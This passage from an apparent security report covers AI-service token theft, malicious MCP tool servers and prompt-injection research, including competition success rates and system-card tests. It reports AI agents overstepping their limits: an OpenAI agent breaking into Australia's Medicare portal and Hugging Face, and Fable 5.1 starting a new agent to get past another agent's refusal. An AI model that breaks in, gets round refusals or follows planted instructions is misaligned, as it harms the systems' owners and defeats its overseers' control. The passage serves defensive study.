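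Google's logs might not distinguish a thief's requests from the user's. If a thief asked Claude to search the mailbox, the request would presumably reach Google from Anthropic's servers with a valid token, as the user's own requests do. The logs would then lack the unfamiliar network addresses that revealed the Gainsight thefts. Anthropic would be better able to detect that someone else was using the session.

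### AI logins in stolen data

The sessions that Anthropic cancelled were a small part of what infostealers collect. In Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, researchers examined one collection of stolen data that a criminal vendor had given away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract paying customers. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. They counted the login tokens for services that offer AI, and how many had not yet expired on the day of the release. Some of their results were:

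| Service | Different tokens | Not yet expired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 86 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Google and Microsoft use one login for all their services, so their figures include many people who only read their email. Anthropic's tokens were on 404 computers, or about 7%. OpenAI is missing from the table because it mostly uses encrypted login tokens, which the researchers counted separately. They found 2,937 of these, most of them OpenAI's. A thief cannot read an encrypted token but may still be able to log in with it.

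The Google figures also help show how much risk connectors add. An infostealer that copies a Claude session often copies the Google session from the same browser, and the thief can then open the mailbox directly. The stolen Claude session matters more for connected data when the infected computer is not logged in to the Google account, or when the Google session has expired but the Claude session has not. This could happen to an employee who connected a work mailbox to a personal Claude account and then used Claude on a home computer.

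An unexpired token may still be useless, because the service may have cancelled it or may accept it only from certain network addresses. Okta wrote that "in theory" thieves would try the unexpired tokens first, but did not report that anyone had used them. The evidence for API keys is somewhat stronger, because the researchers' scanning tool found 24 that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services.

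Other cases show that thieves do use such access. Okta mentions a software architect who received a bill for $25,000, an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, and an AI-testing company that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key. There is also a market for cheap access to AI models. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes one service, Poison Claude, which passes its customers' requests on to Anthropic and had nearly 900 active users. Some sellers, rather than stealing access, use large numbers of false accounts to collect the free credits that AI companies offer to start-ups.

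### The OpenCode Console breach

A thief who wants to use AI models at other people's expense can also target a service that stores many customers' API keys. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an optional hosted service for teams called OpenCode Console. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which then calls the model for each member, so nobody else on the team has to see the key. To a thief, Console is like an integration vendor that stores its customers' OAuth tokens, except that it stores API keys.

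On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder reached an old OpenCode system. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), the company emailed the affected users the next morning and told them to revoke their keys. They made up 1.4% of Console users, but OpenCode did not give the number of people or keys. 杨 (2026), in *OpenCode 遭攻击*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that OpenCode was already retiring the system. The attackers of Klue and Microsoft had probably also used something left over from an earlier project.

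OpenCode said the keys "may have been exposed", but by 19 October it had not confirmed that anyone had copied or used them. Several users said their keys had been used. One reported unauthorised charges of $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, another reported losing $1,700, and others reported charges of $400 at Anthropic and about €200 at Google. The charges could have come from keys stolen elsewhere, but several such reports within days of the intrusion make a connection likely.

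杨 reports that some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode's email arrived. As in the earlier thefts from vendors, the misuse was visible outside the breached company but not in its own systems. A spending limit set in Console would not have applied to the thief's requests, and a key deleted from Console would still have worked.

The AI companies could cancel the keys themselves. Anthropic's Lydia Hallie said the company had revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked, according to 凤凰网's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (18 October 2026). This protected users who had not yet read OpenCode's email, but any program using one of those keys would have stopped working until its owner supplied a new one.

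OpenCode described the intrusion as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation here means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model, and stolen keys would let someone do this without paying or being identified. But OpenCode did not explain the connection or name anyone, and a thief could equally have sold the keys or the access they gave.

The reported losses were money, and no user described in these reports lost mail, files or code. A key to an AI model normally gives access only to the owner's account with the AI company. The Context.ai token was more dangerous because it gave access to an employee's work account, where the attacker could find a way into other systems.

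Braintrust, which runs a platform for evaluating AI products, had given a similar warning. After an intrusion into one of its AWS accounts in 2026, it emailed customers to tell them to replace the keys they had stored there. Secure Blink's *Braintrust confirms AWS cloud breach* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company sent the email "out of an abundance of caution", and Braintrust described the incident as contained. The keys may therefore have been exposed, but this is a weaker finding than the charges that OpenCode's users reported.

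People who used only OpenCode's command-line or desktop application were not affected by the October breach, because their keys never reach the company. The Hacker News reports that these applications keep keys in a database on the user's computer. Storing keys locally avoids a central token store but leaves them exposed to infostealers. Okta reports that newer versions of this malware look specifically for AI keys and the places where AI tools keep their settings.

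## Malicious and faulty tool servers

Like infostealers, malicious tool servers can run on a user's computer. A tool server handles whatever the agent sends or retrieves through it, usually with the user's own credential. Some tool servers have turned out to be malicious, and others, from legitimate companies, had faults that exposed customers' data or let an attacker in.

### A mail tool that copied messages to its author

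Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. It offered a tool server on GitHub that let AI assistants send messages through its service, but it had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published a copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Two days later, according to The Hacker News (2025), version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of outgoing messages.

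The security company Koi discovered this after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The developer didn't answer Koi's request for an explanation, but deleted the package. It was gone from npm by 25 September, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. Copies already installed would keep sending mail to the developer until users removed them.

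The package exposed messages that agents sent through it, including attachments, but not the rest of a user's mailbox. In the version whose code Snyk published, it did not copy messages built from a template. The tool still sent each message as requested, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. The extra recipient would have appeared in the user's email logs, which Postmark advised users to check.

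Nobody knows how many organisations lost mail, and none of the investigators named a victim. Koi's estimate, which it called a guess, was 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, some of which may have come from automated systems.

The developer's reputation may also have mattered less than it first seemed. Koi and Postmark both say the developer built trust over 15 harmless versions, and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But by Snyk's timeline, all the versions appeared within about two days, so few users can have had much experience of the harmless ones. Postmark's name probably did more to persuade them.

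### False tools for cryptocurrency traders

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported on two tool servers on GitHub that purportedly let Claude and other assistants check a user's points at two cryptocurrency exchanges. The servers installed an infostealer and a program that tampers with the clipboard to divert cryptocurrency payments. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the malware started on Windows computers before the agent first used a tool. Requiring the user to approve each use of a tool would therefore not have stopped the malware from starting.

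This case has better evidence of losses than postmark-mcp. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), Apiiro found that the thieves' wallets had received about $49,900 since February. But the same operation had 36 live repositories, so most of the money may have come from people who never installed either tool server.

### Asana's fault

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a tool server that let assistants such as ChatGPT work with its customers' projects and tasks. UpGuard (2025) reports that a fault in the server, apparently present from the first day, could expose one organisation's data to the server's users at another. Asana identified the fault on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code.

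Asana told customers on 16 June. Until then, its public status notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the interruption as maintenance. Like Salesloft's first notice, they gave customers no reason to check whether anyone else had seen their data.

Asana told BleepingComputer that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That figure probably counts customers whose data might have been exposed, since Asana notified every organisation with a user of the tool server. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the fault or viewed another organisation's data, and Asana said the incident did not result from an attack.

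Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This may have been difficult because an assistant can read dozens of tasks to write one summary, so a user could have received another company's information without recognising it.

### The attack on Mittwald's customers

The breach of the German web host Mittwald has the clearest victim count of the 2026 cases. Mittwald's tool server let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports for The Record that an attacker used a flaw in this server to compromise 56 customer projects.

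According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), a German account based on the company's own statements, the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour eight days later, on 4 November, and shut the tool server down.

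The attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the tool server. Each token gave access to every project its user could open, and many of Mittwald's customers are agencies that run websites for clients. One agency employee's token could therefore expose several businesses that had never used the tool server. The Drift breach was similar, but here the tokens opened accounts with the same company that lost them.

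Mittwald revoked all the tokens and told anyone who had used the tool server after 27 October to assume they had been compromised. Those customers also had to replace any passwords and keys stored in their projects. They had to look for login keys they had not created as well, because revoking a session does not remove a key the attacker has added. KIberblick reports that Mittwald found no sign of published customer data. Mittwald is telling affected customers privately whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, so the full loss is not public.

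By 13 November, Mittwald had not said what the flaw was. It may affect only Mittwald if it was in the company's own code, but other companies could have the same flaw if it was in an open-source MCP library. A second attack, on the night of 12 November, used a different weakness in the company's website. Mittwald found no evidence of access to internal systems in that attack.

Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) notes that the company offered no other proof. An ordinary script could explain the speed, as it could in the Vercel breach.

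### Scans of public tool servers

A few incidents cannot show how common weak tool servers are, so researchers have examined large numbers of servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) started with all 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026 and obtained program code for 14,353. Kraishan then used a program to search the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, including accepting connections without a login, forwarding a user's token to another service, and hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description.

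The program found at least one pattern in 15.2% of the servers and at least one it rated serious in 11.1%. Kraishan then had a sample of 294 findings checked by hand, and only 56% were real weaknesses. Accuracy was 71% for findings about missing authentication but only 17% for findings about code that might let an outsider run commands.

Kraishan used these figures to correct the results. For missing authentication and similar exposure, the program flagged 9.57% of servers, and multiplying by 0.71 gives about 6.8%. The corrected figure for all serious weaknesses is roughly 7.6%. It may be slightly low, because the correction removes false alarms but does not add weaknesses the program missed. (The check also covered 120 files with no findings, and two of those had a real weakness.)

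Even the corrected figure does not count breaches. Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so the study cannot show whether outsiders could reach the weak code, whether the servers had access to anything valuable, or whether anyone had attacked them. Half of the servers had at most one star, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so many may have hardly any users.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers instead. More than 21,000 appeared to be reachable on the internet, but Padilla confirmed only 640 as production servers in July 2026. Padilla tested 414 of these and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Vulnerabilities found on live servers are stronger evidence than a pattern in the code, but they do not show that an attacker had found them too.

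Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though some of these may have restricted access with a fixed key instead. Between two of Padilla's measurements, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Padilla takes this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but some of the servers may have been short-lived experiments.

Publicly recorded flaws are much rarer. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 entries from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and confirmed 24 as MCP flaws, most of them critical or high in severity. This count excludes unreported flaws, and people may be more likely to report serious flaws than minor ones.

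Kraishan's scan would probably have missed two of the failures described above, because none of its eight classes of weakness covers an extra recipient on an email or a mix-up between two customers' data. The postmark-mcp package contained no mistake for a scanner to find, since its author added the extra recipient on purpose.

### How a tool server differs from a connected app

| | Connected app | Tool server |
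|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it before use | Often the platform or the customer's administrator | Often only the person who installs it |
| What can change after approval | The vendor's code, though a wider scope normally needs new consent | The code, the tools it offers and the address it runs at |
| Whose credentials it holds | Customers' tokens, in the vendor's token store | The user's key or session, on the user's computer or the provider's servers |
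| Who reads its description | The person who approves it | The person and the AI model |

The lack of review contributed to real incidents. Anyone could publish tools like postmark-mcp or the false trading tools, and a single developer could install them. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by the marketplaces behind 15,465 listed tool servers. Some entries pointed to expired domains, and a stranger who bought such a domain could receive requests meant for the original server. Popularity is a poor substitute for review, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of weaknesses.

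Some platforms leave the decision to customers. Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products a "customer-elected action" and recommends precautions. Asana lets administrators on certain enterprise plans allow or block individual agents, much as they would connected apps. This controls which agents reach Asana, but an administrator would not see that an employee had also installed a hostile mail tool. Connected apps differ only in degree, because the fake Google Docs app of 2017 also reached users without effective review.

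Changes after approval have also caused harm, as postmark-mcp shows. Kraishan examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their identifiers. Most of these changes were to descriptions, and many were probably harmless. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves were malicious, but installed agents get no warning of such changes. The registry also does not record what a server's tools do, so it does not show when they change.

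Connected apps can change as well. Klue's attacker altered the code of an approved product, and the Twitch extension began forwarding tokens after an update. A fixed scope limits what such a change can do, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed only permission to send email, and its users had meant to grant that.

The credentials exposed depend on where the tool server runs. Mittwald's held many users' sessions, so breaking into it was like breaking into an integration vendor. On a user's computer, a malicious server can steal whatever the computer holds, as the fake trading tools did. A tool server might also steal credentials meant for other services. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw that could allow this in MCP's official Python developer kit. The developers have fixed it, and no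 thefts have been reported.

Attacks through tool descriptions have so far appeared only in demonstrations. An agent's model reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, and in April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned that instructions hidden there could manipulate the model. Kraishan's program found no such instructions in the registry, and Kraishan calculated that at most 0.03% of servers contained instructions obvious enough for the program to detect. This limit is too low, because the program recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it scanned. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 repositories gives about 0.09%.

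The people who wrote postmark-mcp and the false trading tools did not need hidden instructions, because they already controlled the code that ran. Hidden instructions would be more useful to someone whose own tool can do little but who wants the agent to misuse another tool, such as the user's mail. That person might not need a tool server at all, because an ordinary email or document can contain the same instructions.

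## Experiments and incidents in which an agent misuses valid access

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant to summarise the complaints in their mailbox, and one complaint contains hidden text asking for the past month's internal messages to be sent to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant forwards the messages as though the engineer had asked it to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, gives a similar example. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to choose a victim.

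In a prompt injection like this one, the assistant's token stays where it is stored, and the mail service receives a valid request from the usual application for something the token's scope permits. Text in a shared document, web page or tool description can have the same effect as the email.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the engineer's request and the stranger's email together, and nothing reliably marks the first as an order and the second as material to read. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in database software by sending commands separately from customers' data, but language models have no equally firm separation.

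### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described an older version of this problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

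The engineer's assistant is a deputy in the same sense. The stranger cannot read the company's internal messages and so gets the assistant to read them.

Hardy's remedy was to attach each permission to the request it was meant for. The compiler would then have used the customer's own permissions for the file the customer named, and the system would have refused access. This is harder to arrange for an assistant, because the hostile instruction arrives during a task the engineer did set. A model may also ignore a planted instruction many times before following it, whereas the compiler made the same mistake every time. Researchers therefore measure how often attacks succeed, and several proposals would limit what an agent is allowed to do even when an attack succeeds.

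### Competitions to mislead agents

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became a common test for prompt injection. It gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, bank or travel service and plants a conflicting instruction in something the agent has to read. The best agents of the time carried out the planted instruction in fewer than a quarter of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the material first.

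Real attackers can change their wording when an attempt fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, could get past it. The study included a competition, with a top prize of $8,000, in which people wrote their own attacks for AgentDojo's tasks against ten models and five defences. A competition entry counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, a sensible condition because a user who gets the expected summary has less reason to look further. For the study's automated attacks, completing the attacker's task was enough to count as a success.

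*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a much larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and got them to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in which the participant addressed the model directly. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A model that refuses a harmful request from its user may therefore still carry it out when the request is in a document.

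The researchers calculated these percentages per "adversarial interaction", which may have included several attempts, rather than per attempt. The overall rate in the same comparison is 12.7%, whereas 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would be about 3.4%. The researchers also ran a subset of the attacks repeatedly, and within ten tries the success rate was close to 100% for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later competition in which participants used only hidden instructions and tried to manipulate an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged by model from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for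 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models probably improved between the two competitions, but the scenarios, the unit of counting and the definition of success also changed, so the eightfold drop in measured success does not show that hidden instructions became eight times less effective. The researchers also found that attacks from the first competition worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not included in it.

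### How one model gets many different scores

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports tests in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they tended to work on several models, in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

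Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection for this comparison, while other companies' models may have had theirs on. If so, the comparison understates Claude's lead. But the scores also depend on which attacks are in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 at its release. In September, when Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%.

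Other tests used attacks developed against Claude models. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that learns from earlier failures. For work in a web browser, Anthropic used attacks that had been effective against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Protection against injection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
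|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | Probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
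| Web browser | 10 | Probes and action filter | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The probes check tool output before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The action filter blocks potentially dangerous actions.

Fable 5.1 can look nearly immune or badly exposed, depending on which figure from this table is quoted. With the probes on, the stronger attacker failed in 87% of its attempts on coding tasks but succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The choice of attacker made an even bigger difference for Opus 5. In the same 40 coding scenarios, without probes, the attack success rate rose from 2.68% with the earlier attacker to 90.93% with the stronger one.

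The average rate also does not show how much the risk varies between tasks. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the earlier attacker with probes on, *p* is 2.05% and *n* is 200, which gives about 98%. But that attacker succeeded in only 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%), so its successes must have been concentrated in some of them. A company therefore cannot work out the risk to its own assistant from the average.

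#### The older model behind the results

Many of the successful attacks recorded for Fable 5.1 worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects that it concerns hacking. In the harder coding test without probes, Opus 4.8 received about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

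A safeguard against one kind of misuse may thus have made another kind easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. However, the filter did not select requests at random, so the attacks it sent to Opus 4.8 may also have been harder to resist than the rest. In Gray Swan's tests, known attacks succeeded almost equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1.

#### Comparisons over time and between companies

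Agents that operate a computer through its screen do seem to have become more resistant to planted instructions. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, followed a planted instruction in 17.8% of single attempts without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's September test also had 14 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in two. The difference is large, though the tests may not have been identical.

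OpenAI's results also show that hidden instructions succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which came from another OpenAI model trained to find weaknesses. It failed on an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, files and similar material. Two months later, GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of hidden ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

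The OpenAI figures are for attacks in the company's own test environments. GPT-6 Sol, at 2.87%, can't be ranked fairly against Fable 5.1, at 12.80% or 0.1%, without using the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for both.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant that can read a user's mail and documents. Exploiting the flaw, called EchoLeak, required no interaction by the user, as Cross notes. The victim did not have to approve an application or open an attachment, so training staff to be suspicious would not have helped much.

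The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before the details became public in June 2025. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and there are no publicly known cases of attackers using it.

EchoLeak is better evidence than a test with a simulated mailbox, because it affected a product that companies were already using. But it shows only what an attacker could have done. Microsoft's repair fixed only one weakness in one product. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

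### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is trying to mislead it. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

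OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

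The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). This is compatible with OpenAI's description, since internal program files are not public. However, the reassurance about patients' records comes from OpenAI's review of its own agent.

The agent used no account or password, so this was a break-in and not a misuse of valid access. It is relevant to connected agents because, when the agent could not get the data it was looking for, it found another source and got past that source's limits. An agent that behaved this way inside a company might not need to break in, because it could find a password in a support ticket or shared file that it already had permission to read.

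#### When the government was told

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI first told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

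Most of the delay was therefore on OpenAI's side, including four weeks between its internal record and its email, though the government was also slow to pass the warning along internally. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the response.

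#### Smaller cases at Anthropic

Anthropic found less serious behaviour of this kind when it monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, the model got around a restriction to achieve some version of what the user wanted. In one case, a second agent refused to review a code change because the instruction had not come directly from the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that a new agent might take the instruction as the user's if it appeared where a user's first message normally goes, and then started one.

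This resembles the confused deputy problem, except that the party using someone else's authority was an AI model. If a company requires one agent to get a user's approval before another acts, it would need a way to verify where the approval came from.

Anthropic also found that some training exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related behaviour appeared in exercises outside that training. It removed the faulty exercises from later training runs. An agent with this habit could exceed its permissions even if its own token had a narrow scope.

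### Do laboratory rates exaggerate the danger?

The highest rates probably overstate how often attacks would succeed in practice. Anthropic calls its tests of coding and computer use "deliberately permissive", because the automated attacker practises on the same scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A stranger writing to the furniture company would not know which assistant the engineer uses or what instructions it has, and repeated strange emails might attract attention. Anthropic also switched off protections that are always on in some of its products. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in real use.

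Attackers have also had easier methods than prompt injection. The people who stole tokens from Salesloft and Klue could query customers' records directly, without manipulating a model's output each time. Prompt injection becomes more attractive when tokens are harder to steal or when an agent has access that no token stored by a vendor provides.

A low success rate can still matter if an attacker can easily make many attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, an email sent once to each of a thousand similar assistants would succeed about once on average, without creating the suspicious repetition that Anthropic mentions. This is only an illustration, because a rate from 37 test scenarios may not apply to real mailboxes. The low rate does suggest that Anthropic's example, in which the email compromises every agent that summarises it, is too pessimistic for its current models.

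Defenders of the laboratory results also argue that the small number of known victims proves little, since few organisations could detect this kind of misuse. As South pointed out, services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. In the mailbox example, the mail log would show that the engineer's account forwarded some messages. To find the cause, the company would also need a record of what the assistant had read just before, and someone would have to connect the two records.

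OpenAI's experience supports this argument. Before the Medicare incident became public, another of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the intrusion lasted days and that OpenAI noticed it only well after others had contained it. OpenAI was running the agent itself and had far more expertise than a typical customer of an AI product, but it also had billions of runs to search. A furniture company with one assistant would have much less to check.

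These cases make undetected misuse plausible, but they don't show that it is common. The token thefts also looked like legitimate use in many logs, yet victims found out when somebody used a stolen key or sent an extortion demand. Victims would probably discover a large theft by prompt injection in the same way, but they might never discover an attacker who read a few mailboxes and didn't openly use the contents.

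## How long the compromises lasted, how far they reached, and what agents change

Investigators and victims of the token thefts published enough dates to show how long some attackers had access. Much less is public about breaches of agent products, so most claims about what agents change rest on tests or argument.

### Four breaches compared

The table uses the four intervals of dwell time and the four parts of blast radius defined earlier. Some of its figures are minimums, because investigators could date only the activity they found.

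| | Salesloft Drift | Gainsight | Klue | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold at the vendor | Up to 167 days | Unknown, if there was one | About 1 day of visible activity | Start not published; ended March 2026 |
| Misuse of tokens | 10 days in all; 4.5 at Cloudflare | 4 days or 4 weeks | About 1 day | Not published |
| Time to revocation | 12 days in all; 8 at Cloudflare | 28 days from the first test of the tokens | About 1 day for Salesforce | Not published |
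| Time until the customer is told | 11 days at Cloudflare | Not published | 2 days for a general alert; 15 at ControlUp | Not published |
| Customers in the token store | Not published; 700 possibly affected | Not published; 285 tokens in the attackers' file | Not published; at least 15 affected | Hundreds of users possibly affected |
| Systems the tokens opened | Salesforce and Google mail; others possible | Salesforce | Salesforce and Gong; others possible | One employee's Google account; others possible |
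| Actions the scope permitted | Reading and exporting; full list not published | Reading; full list not published | Reading and exporting; full list not published | "Allow All"; full list not published |
| Further credentials in the data | 104 Cloudflare tokens, and other victims' secrets | Not published | None found at Huntress | Secrets of some Vercel customers |

The same breach can last much longer at an integration vendor than at one of its customers. By Clari/Salesloft's dates, the Drift attacker was active at the vendor for about 37 times as long as in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. The shorter period is more relevant to a customer that wants to know how long it has to notice a thief, and the longer one is more relevant to a vendor.

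The Gainsight case also involves a delay that none of the four intervals covers, between the theft of a token and its first use. If someone copied the tokens around August 2023, when Gainsight's systems held the complete set, then the tokens went unused for about 26 months before the attackers tested them, and there was no misuse to detect during that time.

Context.ai, the only agent product in the table, has no figure for any of the four intervals. Vercel (2026) gives no dates for the attacker's access in its bulletin. One other delay can be narrowed to between 19 and 49 days. Context.ai stopped the intruder on an unspecified day in March 2026 but recognised only on 19 April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Nothing published shows whether it made any difference that the product was an agent.

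### Cloudflare's five days and Klue's one

According to Cloudflare's logs, the attacker first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August 2025 and finished the main export at 11:15 on 17 August, 4 days and 13 hours later. The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, or about 0.05% of that time. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare heard about the theft three days after that.

An alarm on the first day would have prevented most of this loss. The attacker retrieved some case data about 21 hours after logging in, but did not start the main export until more than three days later. Larsen and colleagues date the first thefts, at other companies, to 8 August. If someone had noticed those within a day and revoked all of Drift's tokens, the attacker would never have got into Cloudflare's account.

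Klue's customers had roughly that kind of alarm in June 2026. Datadog saw the first activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Klue says Salesforce warned it on 12 June and that it replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. If Klue meant morning in Vancouver, where it is based, that was 18 to 30 hours after the first activity.

But this attacker did not spend days studying each account. *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026), published by Obsidian Security, which sells monitoring for SaaS applications, describes the timing at four affected organisations. All times below are counted from the attacker's first probe of organisation A.

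| Organisation | First probe | Theft begins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 hours | At once |
| B | About 3.5 hours | About 4 hours |
| C | About 3.5 hours | About 10 hours |
| D | About 11 hours | About 11 hours |

Organisation A lost about 13.9 million records. The theft from D continued overnight for about 12 hours and ended roughly 23 hours after the first probe of A. An alarm three hours after that probe, followed by immediate revocation, could have protected B, C and D completely. By the time Salesforce warned Klue, the attacker had probably taken data from all four. Revocation still prevented further theft from these companies and from any that the attacker had not yet reached.

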